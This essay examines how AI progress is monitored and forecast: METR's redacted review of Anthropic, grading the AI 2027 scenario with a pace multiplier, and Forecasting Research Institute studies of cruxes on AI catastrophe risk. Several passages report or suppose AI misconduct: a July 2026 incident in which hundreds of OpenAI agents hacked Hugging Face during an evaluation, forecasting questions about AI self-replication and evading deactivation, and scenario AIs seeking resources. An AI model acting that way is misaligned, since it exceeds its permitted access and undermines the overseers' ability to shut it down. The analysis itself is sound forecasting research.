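*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, finds that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. It recommends carefully designed transparency requirements and more systematic collection of existing indicators. Sarma and colleagues propose that companies track the same measures, such as the share of experiments run by AI agents, in a common format so that they could later share the results with regulators. A common format would help most with comparisons, since nobody can currently say whether 26 percent at Anthropic is high or low for the industry.

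Monitoring has gone furthest where developers have given outsiders access to internal information. Anthropic gave METR data about its training and compute, along with unreleased models' scores. This allowed METR to report, with low confidence, that it saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what was speeding up AI development would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

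McCandlish's argument has some force, since a warning is less useful if it accelerates the danger. But it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement, though others still can't verify that judgment. A second group of evaluators with the same access could check METR's conclusions without publishing the evidence. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic has said it will embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own employees. If those evaluators can publish their disagreements with the company and with one another, outsiders will have a much better idea of how far to trust the numbers.

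## Checking a scenario against events

If a detailed scenario gives figures for revenue, benchmark scores and the speed of research in a given month, anyone can compare them with that month's actual figures and see whether events are ahead of the scenario, behind it, or taking a different course.

Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and several colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, with many predictions that people could check. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. In early 2027, AI takes over the company's programming. By the end of that year, AI has reached superintelligence, meaning it is far better than people at essentially all intellectual work. The story splits into alternative endings late on, and appendices give the numerical forecasts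 behind it.

Many of the predictions give a number and a date. In the scenario, by the end of 2026 the leading company takes in $55 billion a year and is valued at $2.5 trillion, and AI makes the software side of AI research 1.9 times as fast. In a central version of the authors' model, AI completes coding tasks three working weeks long with 80 percent reliability by then. Nobody can properly check that task length, because METR's tasks don't give reliable measurements above 16 hours, and three working weeks is 120 hours.

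AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the group behind the scenario, describes how to use it as a yardstick:

1. Write a concrete, detailed path for how you think the future will go.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly following the path or going in another direction. If they are following it, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the scenario.
4. Make your expectations for the rest of the path correspondingly faster or slower.

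### The pace multiplier

The comparison in the third step gives a number called the pace multiplier:

> pace = progress that actually happened / progress in the scenario over the same period

A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast as in the scenario. Suppose a scenario has a company's revenue doubling twice in a year, from $5 billion to $20 billion, but actual revenue doubles only once, to $10 billion. The pace is 0.5 if measured in doublings, but 0.33 if measured in dollars, because revenue grew by $5 billion instead of $15 billion. A grader therefore has to choose a scale for each quantity before calculating its pace, and doublings are usually the better choice for quantities that grow exponentially.

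The fourth step turns the pace into a new date:

> new date = April 2025 + (scenario's date − April 2025) / pace

The takeoff in *AI 2027* begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication, and ends 12 months later. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at about 0.65 times the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff would begin 32 months after publication (21 divided by 0.65), in December 2027, and end after 51 months, in mid-2029.

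The group thought that stretching the whole story evenly in this way was too simple. It expected the computing power used for training and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in later years, so the later part of the path should stretch more than the early part. To correct for this, the group first adjusted its mathematical model of AI progress so that the takeoff came at the evenly stretched dates without the slowdown. It then restored the slowdown, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model left out AI's possible contribution to designing better hardware, which would shorten the takeoff.

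*AI 2027* described faster progress than some of its authors expected, so a pace of 0.65 does not necessarily indicate a failed forecast. The scenario had a "superhuman coder" arriving in March 2027, while Lifland's median date was 2030. A pace of about 0.4 would have matched his forecast.

Scenarios of this kind tend to run fast even when every step in them is the most likely one. Suppose a scenario has eight steps, and each has a 60 percent chance of taking three months and a 40 percent chance of taking a year. A writer who always picks the more likely length gets a 24-month scenario, but the average total is about 53 months. Ordinary progress would then have a pace of about 0.45 relative to the scenario.

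### The grades for 2025

| Category | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Coding benchmark | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| Time horizon | A rising curve for tasks completed with 80% success | 1.04 or 0.66 times the pace, depending on which curve counts |
| Revenue | $18 billion a year for the leading company | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| Valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
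| Research speed-up | Growth during 2025 | A year-end level close to the one assumed for the start |
| Compute | Growth in several measures | Mostly on pace, with the largest training run in doubt |

Scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real problems in software, rose by 2.5 points, compared with 13 in the scenario. Respondents to a survey on AI in 2025 also set their forecasts too high, expecting 88 percent by the end of the year when the actual figure was 81. But they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two, so whether AI seemed ahead of expectations depended on which of the two measures someone followed.

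The compute grade depends on a guess about training runs that companies may have kept secret. The AI Futures Project thought, but was extremely uncertain, that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

The group judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace. AI agents that use a computer on someone's behalf appeared in 2025 and struggled to find regular users, while agents that write code quickly became popular. The clearest miss was the race between companies. The group estimated the real lead among the top American developers at zero to two months, far less than OpenBrain's lead in the scenario.

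Qualitative grades leave more room for argument. In the scenario, late 2025 had no incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, except ones that users deliberately provoked. xAI's chatbot Grok then called itself "MechaHitler," partly because of what users had asked it and partly on its own, and the group could not decide how much this counted against the scenario. Some of the correct predictions are also weak evidence for the scenario. For example, it describes companies training models to follow a written specification of their behavior, which the group admits they were already doing when the scenario came out.

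A few months earlier, a similar check by an outside reader, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that essentially every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, and concluded that progress was about a month behind. If that delay stays constant, a takeoff due in January 2027 comes in February. But if AI is progressing at 0.83 times the scenario's pace, taking six months to cover what the scenario covers in five, the takeoff comes in May. One early check cannot show which is right, though the later grades suggest that the gap was growing.

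### How the choice of average changes the date

The 65 percent figure summarizes predictions with very different grades, and there is more than one reasonable way to combine them. The AI Futures Project averaged within each category and then across the categories, which gave 58 to 66 percent. Weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent.

The difference arises because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which was mostly on pace. Suppose those seven ran at full pace and the other eight, spread over four categories, ran at half pace. The average over predictions would be 0.73, and the average over categories would be 0.60. The group preferred to average over categories because it was less unsure about compute than about how capable a given amount of compute would make AI. That's a good reason, but a group that chooses its weights after seeing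 the results can always find a good reason for some choice. It would have been better to publish the weights with the scenario.

A drawing mistake had an even larger effect. The group's published graph of the time horizons that would fit the scenario showed the wrong curve. The time horizons METR measured were rising at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve. The published curve is the right one for judging the forecasters' record, since otherwise forecasters could excuse any error by correcting it later. The corrected curve is better for estimating how fast AI is progressing relative to the scenario.

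Even the corrected curve shows what the scenario implies under only one model. The original model gives a time horizon of three weeks for the end of 2026, while the group's newer model gives about a year for a path at the speed of *AI 2027*. A measured time horizon of three weeks at that point would therefore be on schedule under the original model but far behind under the newer one.

Dividing 21 months by each pace shows how much these choices affect the dates. None of the dates includes the correction for slower growth in compute and labor.

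| Choice | Pace | Takeoff begins |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon only, corrected curve | 1.04 | December 2026 |
| Median of single predictions | 0.84 | May 2027 |
| Mean of single predictions | 0.75 | August 2027 |
| Time horizon only, published curve | 0.66 | November 2027 |
| The group's overall figure | 0.65 | December 2027 |
| Lowest average over categories | 0.58 | April 2028 |

The research speed-up raises a different problem, because the estimate of its starting point changed after publication. The group wrote *AI 2027* before METR published the trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The group later decided that it had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of the year was about the same as its original estimate for the start, and the grade for this category was only 17 percent.

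Suppose, for example, that the scenario had AI speeding up research by 10 percent at the start of the year and 25 percent at the end, and the best estimate for the end is now 12 percent. Measured from the original 10 percent, the speedup grew by 2 of the predicted 15 points, a pace of 0.13. If the true starting value was zero, it grew by 12 points, a pace of 0.8. One of the graders at the AI Futures Project said the low grade was "arguably" too harsh. The low grade fairly describes how far behind the scenario AI was, but it is a poor guide to how fast AI was moving, and only the speed belongs in a formula that projects future dates.

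### Three revisions in 2026

In April, the group moved its forecasts to earlier dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast the arrival of an "automated coder," an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because new measurements had led him to shorten his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, a judgment he made because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

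In August the group graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and put progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. At 75 percent the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent in early 2028. These dates come from the simple formula, so they are comparable with February's uncorrected date of December 2027, not its corrected date of mid-2028.

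The list of predictions had changed, so the rise from 65 to 75 percent doesn't show that AI had sped up by that much. The AI Futures Project removed the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, where the scenario had done badly, and the compute predictions for late 2025, where it had done fairly well. It also began to estimate the research speed-up separately for public and internal models.

The largest error in August concerned public interest in AI, which had not risen in the survey the group was using. In comments under the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one of the graders accepted that this category was relevant to judging the scenario but not its timing, since AI doesn't improve faster when the public notices it. Leaving the category out would have produced earlier dates. The distinction is sensible and also applies to valuations, though less strongly because investors' money pays for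 compute.

The chapter on mid-2026 matched events less well than the one before it. In the story, China's government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a top priority, and OpenBrain protects itself against sophisticated criminals and disloyal employees. The group saw no sign of such changes in China and did not think that OpenAI or Anthropic had achieved that level of security. Revenue did keep growing quickly, and Anthropic's was growing faster than OpenAI's. You and Bye (2026) reported in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year. If that growth continued, it would pass the scenario's figure of $55 billion around December, roughly on schedule.

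The third revision was much bigger. METR had estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that the scenario reaches five months later. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this below 4 percent. They all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. At roughly that point, a company would rather have AI researchers without any humans than the best human researchers without any AI.

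The figure of 1.7 covers all progress, including progress from more compute, while the scenario's 1.9 covers only software research. If software accounted for half of progress and everything else kept its old speed, software research would have to go 2.4 times as fast, more than the scenario's 1.9, for total progress to go 1.7 times as fast. At the low end of METR's range, with a total speed-up of 1.3 and 80 percent of the increase due to AI, the same calculation gives about 1.5 for software, which would probably put Anthropic behind the scenario. The claim of a five-month lead therefore depends on METR's central estimate being about right, and METR wrote that much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

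The five-month lead also shows the limits of using a single pace to compare events with the scenario. If the whole scenario were running five months early, AI would have taken over programming at some company in October 2026. But The Indian Express reports that human researchers were still in control at Anthropic, and that most of the acceleration came from their use of AI as an assistant. In the scenario, a speed-up of this size comes at about the time AI takes over programming, whereas in reality it came earlier. Either full automation is close and will speed up research much more, or AI can double the pace of research while people remain necessary, which would differ from what *AI 2027* describes.

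In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed with the direction of the revision but thought some people were taking it too far. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also thought much of the change was overdue, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing a similar internal pace for months. His argument is reasonable, but a company's statements about its own speed are much weaker evidence than an outside group's examination of its data.

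### Counting predictions instead of measuring pace

An independent online tracker follows 53 predictions from *AI 2027* and gives each a status. At one count in 2026, 14 were confirmed, three were ahead of schedule, ten were on track, four were behind, 13 were "emerging" and nine were not yet testable. The tracker's summary lists 27 of the 53, or 51 percent, as confirmed, ahead or on track. Excluding the predictions that were emerging or not yet testable raises the share to 27 of 31, or 87 percent. Both figures are correct, but quoting only one could give a misleading impression of the scenario's success.

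The tracker is useful for finding evidence on a particular prediction, because each prediction has its own page with arguments on both sides and a statement of what would change its status. The total is less useful, because it gives a prediction that was nearly certain in 2025 the same weight as one that hardly anyone else was making, and it does not distinguish a prediction that is a month late from one that is a year late.

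Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and that the US government would eventually run an AGI project. A scorecard published two years later grades eight of his predictions, and the same difficulty is easier to see in this shorter list.

| Prediction | Grade in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
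| Models outperform college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| More compute and better algorithms each add about half a power of ten a year | On track |
| Investment accelerates toward a trillion dollars | On track, ahead of his figures |
| Open-source models fade, leaving US companies with a lasting advantage | Wrong |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open |
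| The US government starts a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion begins between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

Three of the four predictions with a verdict were on track, but the wrong one supported much of his policy argument. He wanted AI companies to guard their algorithms and models like state secrets so that the United States could keep its lead. If open models are only three to six months behind, as the scorecard estimates, secrecy would gain the United States only a few months. A monitor deciding whether to follow his advice should have given that one prediction more weight than the other three combined.

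The verdict also depends on how one reads the prediction. The best models are still closed, so a narrow version of it came true. The grader chose the broader version because the policy argument needs it, and noted that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reverse the verdict. Recording that condition now will make a later change of grade harder to dismiss as the grader simply changing their mind.

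### Whether the risks came first

The maintainer of the *AI 2027* tracker noticed that most of the predictions about raw capability seemed to be running late, while some about security and government were early. The main example of an early one is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software security flaws on its own, an ability it had picked up from general training in coding and reasoning. In the scenario, a model called Agent-2 reaches this level in early 2027. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, nine months or more earlier. Conflict between AI companies and the US Defense Department also seemed to be arriving early.

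There is little evidence that risks generally run ahead of capabilities. Only three of the 53 predictions had the status "ahead." Finding security flaws is itself a capability, so that example shows one dangerous skill arriving before other skills, not a risk arriving without the capability behind it. The comparison also mixes periods, because the late predictions included benchmark scores for 2025, while the early ones concerned events that the scenario places in 2027. Faster progress in 2026 would produce the same pattern even if risks and capabilities always moved together. The research speed-up, which is as close to raw capability as anything in the scenario, went from the worst grade in February to reportedly five months ahead of schedule in November.

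A narrower version of the claim holds up better: capabilities can arrive in a different order from the one in a scenario, and defenders who wait for the earlier items will miss a dangerous capability that arrives first. A defender who had planned to secure important software once models scored 85 percent on SWE-bench would have been tracking the wrong measure. It's safer to test for each dangerous capability directly.

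### Whether the early chapters support the later ones

By late 2026 the first half of *AI 2027* had matched events fairly well, apart from its speed. People worry about the second half, in which AI improves itself into superintelligence within a year.

There is a decent argument that the early predictions AI 2027 got right support its later account of a takeoff. The same process drives both, since OpenBrain's AI already helps with research in the early chapters and does more of it later. If compute, revenue and coding ability had stalled in 2025, the takeoff could hardly have happened on anything like the scenario's schedule, so their growth ruled out several ways the scenario could have failed. AI 2027 also anticipated with some skill what AI companies would try to do, which matters for the later chapters too.

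But many other futures would begin with the same events. A person who expected AI to transform the economy over decades could also have predicted unreliable agents, popular coding tools and fast-growing revenue for 2025. Suppose the events of 2025 had a 60 percent chance if a takeoff was coming and a 50 percent chance if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, and someone who had given the takeoff a 20 percent chance would raise it to 23 percent. The Plateau scenario is an extreme case, because its two endings have identical text until a training run finishes, so accuracy up to that point would not favor either ending.

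The later chapters also contain many details that the early ones don't cover. For example, the scenario's most advanced systems come to value for their own sake things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as gaining resources. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the podcast AXRP, Lifland recalled that the authors gave this outcome a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 percent, because any specific guess about an AI's goals is unlikely to be right. Even many correct revenue forecasts should not raise that figure much.

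The pace multiplier makes this problem worse, because it allows almost any shortfall to be counted as a delay. At a pace of 0.3, the takeoff would begin in early 2031, and the scenario could still be described as "on track, but slow." The group's third step is to consider whether events are going in another direction, but the group sets no rule for deciding. One possible rule is to write a new scenario, rather than extend the old one's timeline, when the pace differs widely between categories. If one quantity is moving at full pace and another at a fifth of it, a single speed no longer describes what is happening.

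The AI Futures Project has relied only lightly on the method. In its February grading, the project guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident that a takeoff would or wouldn't begin in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for the automated coder by only one month to account for the 75 percent pace. He was encouraged that three other methods gave similar dates, but he had estimated the inputs to all three himself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Three forecasters who had the same grades still disagreed widely. In Lifland and colleagues' August update, the median dates were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

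METR's finding changed all of their views because it bears on the point where the scenarios diverge. Someone who expects slow change can accept rapid growth in revenue, but would not have expected AI to nearly double the pace of AI research by 2026. The group's own model had not predicted it either. An observation that had a 4 percent chance under the fast view is still evidence for that view if it had a 0.5 percent chance under the slow one, since the likelihood ratio is eight. But it also suggests that something is wrong with the fast model. In November the group had several possible explanations but no firm conclusion, and its extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028.

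It remains unclear whether the speed-up compounds, meaning that faster research produces better AI, which makes research faster again. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If it doesn't, Anthropic might go on making two years of progress each year, which would be remarkable but would not be the takeoff in *AI 2027*. A second measurement by METR in mid-2027 could help to distinguish the two cases. If AI progress were still only about 1.7 times as fast, that would count against the later chapters of *AI 2027*, even if every prediction for 2025 had come true on time.

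## Near-term questions in disputes about long-run risk

METR's findings at Anthropic changed the views of forecasters who already took a rapid takeoff seriously. It is harder to find evidence that would narrow their disagreement with people who think AI has almost no chance of causing a catastrophe this century. The two sides cannot wait until 2100 to see who was right, so some researchers have looked for questions that will be answered within a few years and should change at least one side's mind.

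### How a near-term answer changes a long-run forecast

Let C be a catastrophe caused by AI before 2100, and let Q be an event that either will or won't have happened by 2030. A person's probability of C is an average of two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely Q is:

> P(C) = P(C | Q) × P(Q) + P(C | not Q) × P(not Q)

Anyone who states P(C), P(Q) and P(C | Q) has therefore committed to the remaining number as well:

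> P(C | not Q) = (P(C) − P(C | Q) × P(Q)) / (1 − P(Q))

It also follows that people cannot coherently expect to become more worried on average. A skeptic who gives the catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance can give at most a 10 percent chance that the answer will raise that figure to 1 percent or more.

In a hypothetical example, Q is a finding by outside evaluators that an AI system can copy itself to other computers and keep running after its developer tries to shut it off. A worried forecaster puts the probability of the catastrophe at 20 percent, of Q at 30 percent, and of the catastrophe given Q at 35 percent. If Q does not occur, her probability of the catastrophe falls to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.30) / 0.70, or 13.6 percent. A skeptic who puts the same three probabilities at 0.1, 1 and 2 percent falls to 0.08 percent.

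| | Now | Chance of Q | If Q happens | If Q fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecaster | 20% | 30% | 35% | 13.6% |
| Skeptic | 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 0.08% |
| Gap in points | 19.9 | | 33 | 13.5 |

Most of the disagreement remains whether or not Q happens. If it doesn't, the worried forecaster lowers her probability of catastrophe by about a third but still thinks one is 168 times as likely as the skeptic does. If Q happens, the skeptic's probability rises twentyfold, but whether the two have moved closer depends on the measure. The gap in percentage points grows because her probability rises by more points than his, while the ratio of her probability to his falls from 200 now to 17.5.

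One way to measure how informative Q is would be to average the change it causes. That gives about 9 points for the worried forecaster and 0.04 points for the skeptic, which makes Q look worthless to him. But he is nearly certain already, so even an infallible oracle would probably tell him little he did not believe. A fairer measure compares Q with the oracle. It starts from a person's uncertainty, which is zero at 0 or 100 percent and highest at 50 percent:

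> H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)
>
> value of Q = H(P(C)) − [P(Q) × H(P(C | Q)) + P(not Q) × H(P(C | not Q))]

The oracle would remove all uncertainty about C, so its value is H(P(C)). By this measure, Q is worth 5.6 percent as much as the oracle to the worried forecaster and 5.4 percent as much to the skeptic.

The share of the disagreement that Q would settle is the percentage by which the gap between the two forecasts is expected to shrink once Q is answered. The two forecasters get different results because they disagree about how likely a yes is. She expects the gap to shrink by about 3 percent. He expects it to shrink by 31 percent, because he is almost sure that the answer will be no and that she will then have to lower her forecast. One compromise is to take the geometric mean of their odds on Q, which gives a yes a 6 percent chance. The expected gap is then 14.7 points, so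 Q would settle about a quarter of the disagreement. When researchers tried this with real people, even their best question settled a far smaller share.

### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a four-month forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-term questions, took part. The median AI expert gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent. The institute rewarded participants for persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much.

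Some readers suspected that the two sides had not spent long enough on each other's arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 follow-up by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, tested this with 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers. The researchers found the concerned group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and through a wider search. During April and May 2023, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view before they looked for cruxes.

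This produced about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and an hour on each of four others. Almost all the questions would resolve by 2030. Participants estimated the chance of each event and the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 if that event happened. The researchers then used the identity above to calculate the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that left humanity with under a million people or a tiny economy for at least a million years.

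The discussions hardly narrowed the gap. The skeptics' median forecast went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the concerned group's from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them credited the attention policymakers and the public were giving AI after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement.

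The question that brought people closest together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources, and evade deactivation "in the wild." Counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions, it was the best convergent question for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant.

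In the pair that Rosenberg and colleagues used to represent the typical case, the skeptic started at 0.2 percent and the concerned participant at 22.9 percent. They gave the METR finding a 15 and a 31.5 percent chance. With the finding, their forecasts would be 0.22 and 30.5 percent, and without it, 0.196 and 19.4 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would settle about 5 percent of this pair's disagreement, or roughly one point out of 22.7. (They measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale. A plain average of the two possible gaps gives 4.6 percent.)

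That small convergence would come mainly from the concerned participants, whose median risk estimate would fall from 25 percent to 22.8 percent after several years without the finding. The median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold if METR did report these abilities, but the median skeptic gave such a report only a 1 percent chance.

Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median participant on each side would learn nothing about the risk from whether US economic growth averaged at least 4 percent until 2030, whether AI wrote hit apps and published review articles on its own, or whether the US government required testing before release. Participants had only ten minutes on each question, and some thought 4 percent growth would not be very unusual. A question about more extreme growth might have been more useful, although participants disagreed about whether growth above 15 percent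 a year would show that AI was controllable or that it was dangerously powerful.

Each group would learn most from its own peers. For the skeptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would come to put the risk at 5 percent or more. Among questions due by 2030, the most informative for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their estimates. The median skeptic would not react at all to the researchers' change of mind, so in expectation that question would increase the typical pair's disagreement by about 10 percent. This pattern need not reflect tribal loyalty, because someone who trusts a colleague's reasoning can assume that a large change of mind followed some new evidence.

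### Joining questions into a tree

Rosenberg and colleagues asked about one event at a time, but forecasters will see combinations of events. Suppose the worried forecaster in the invented case also considers R, the discovery by 2032 of a reliable way to stop AI systems from copying themselves. If Q has happened, she gives R a 40 percent chance. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent with both Q and R, and at 45 percent with Q but not R. Weighted by the chance of R, these average to the 35 percent she gives for catastrophe if Q happens. Q followed by R would therefore return her to her original 20 percent, which separate questions about Q and R would not show.

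A conditional tree is a diagram of such branches. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Conditional Trees* as a simplified Bayesian network, a map of events and how the probability of each depends on the others. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 AI experts and a few superforecasters about which events would change their minds, and produced 75 questions. Superforecasters then gave the conditional forecasts needed to score the questions. Those due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites.

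That is good evidence that asking experts what would change their minds works better than choosing questions by popularity. But a score nine times as high as a very small one can still be small, and the scores show what would inform superforecasters, who began with low estimates of the risk. A question could also score well without bringing two people closer to agreement, as the question about safety researchers did. In August 2024 the institute opened the four most informative questions to the public, and Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) pairs each with the question of whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100.

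### What has happened to the questions since 2023

Most of the 2023 questions remain open until 2030, but events have caught up with several.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of a set of famous open mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | Possibly met, if a claim by OpenAI holds |
| AI forecasts better than a team of superforecasters | 33% | 19% | Close |
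| A developer disables a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | Arguably met |
| METR or a similar group finds the three dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | Open, with partial evidence |
| AI investment falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% | 5% | Moving the other way |

The mathematics question covers the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems that carry a million dollars each. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. One of the problems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, and OpenAI made a claim about these equations in September 2026 (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). If mathematicians accept the claim as a solution to the prize problem, experts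 were too cautious until very recently.

Yet participants in 2023 did not expect a solution to change their views much. The median skeptic would put the risk at 0.12 percent with a solution and 0.10 percent without one. The concerned group would be slightly less worried with a solution, putting the risk at 20 percent instead of 24. A historic achievement can do almost nothing to resolve this dispute, as with the televised programming contest in the earlier example.

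AI is also approaching superforecasters' accuracy. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) compares them by Brier score, a measure of error on which lower is better. As of October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101. In a spring 2026 tournament, a bot ranked 33rd among 1,130 people but also 33rd among the 54 who answered most of the questions. Good Judgment, which employs many superforecasters, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary of a survey made them sound too confident that AI would soon catch up. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but a summary can easily omit forecasters' reservations.

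The question about disabling an AI system lists autonomous hacking among the behaviors that count as power-seeking. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's August investigation found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI moved to contain them and later paused some of its training. The hacking clearly fits the list, but people can dispute whether stopping a group of agents counts as disabling the system they run on.

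The attack is also partial evidence on the METR question. Agents that break into another company's computers have one of the skills they would need to spread. But OpenAI contained them, so the incident does not show that they could evade deactivation. The question requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities.

### Whether accurate forecasters worry more

If near-term accuracy were a guide to judgment about the distant future, people could settle the dispute by checking who had the better record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines this for the 2022 tournament, in which 38 of the 172 questions now have known answers. They cover AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and energy technology. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain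 experts were about equally accurate overall.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. On four questions about it, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. One of the four was whether AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent, and it happened in July 2025.

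The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on near-term questions and their estimates of long-run risk. One possible reason is that someone can forecast the price of solar power accurately without any special insight into what goals a very capable AI system would have. The test was also weak, because few of the 38 questions concerned AI and many people in each group held similar views.

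The AI results do bear on the dispute about the pace of AI. An observer who had trusted both groups equally on that question should now favor the experts. Using the averages as a rough guide, the likelihood ratio is about 2.5, which would raise the observer's confidence in the experts from 50 to 72 percent. The four results share a cause, so they count as one piece of evidence. They support the experts' view of how fast AI improves, but not their view of how dangerous it will be.

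An argument that skeptics could reasonably have made in 2024 is now weaker. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued that if a long argument fails to move smart people with good forecasting records, it is probably not good enough. But the superforecasters' records were mostly in geopolitics, and they have since done worse on AI than the experts they declined to follow. Their resistance is still some evidence against such an argument, but less than their general reputation would suggest.

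### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026 it asked them about AGI, defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming this would happen, experts gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters gave 2047.

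The superforecasters' date is slightly earlier, so different AGI dates do not explain the groups' different estimates of extinction risk. The 2023 study also suggested this, since its skeptics gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and its concerned group gave 88 percent.

The forecasts behind these medians are very uncertain. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. The dates may also be too late. The Forecasting Research Institute notes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

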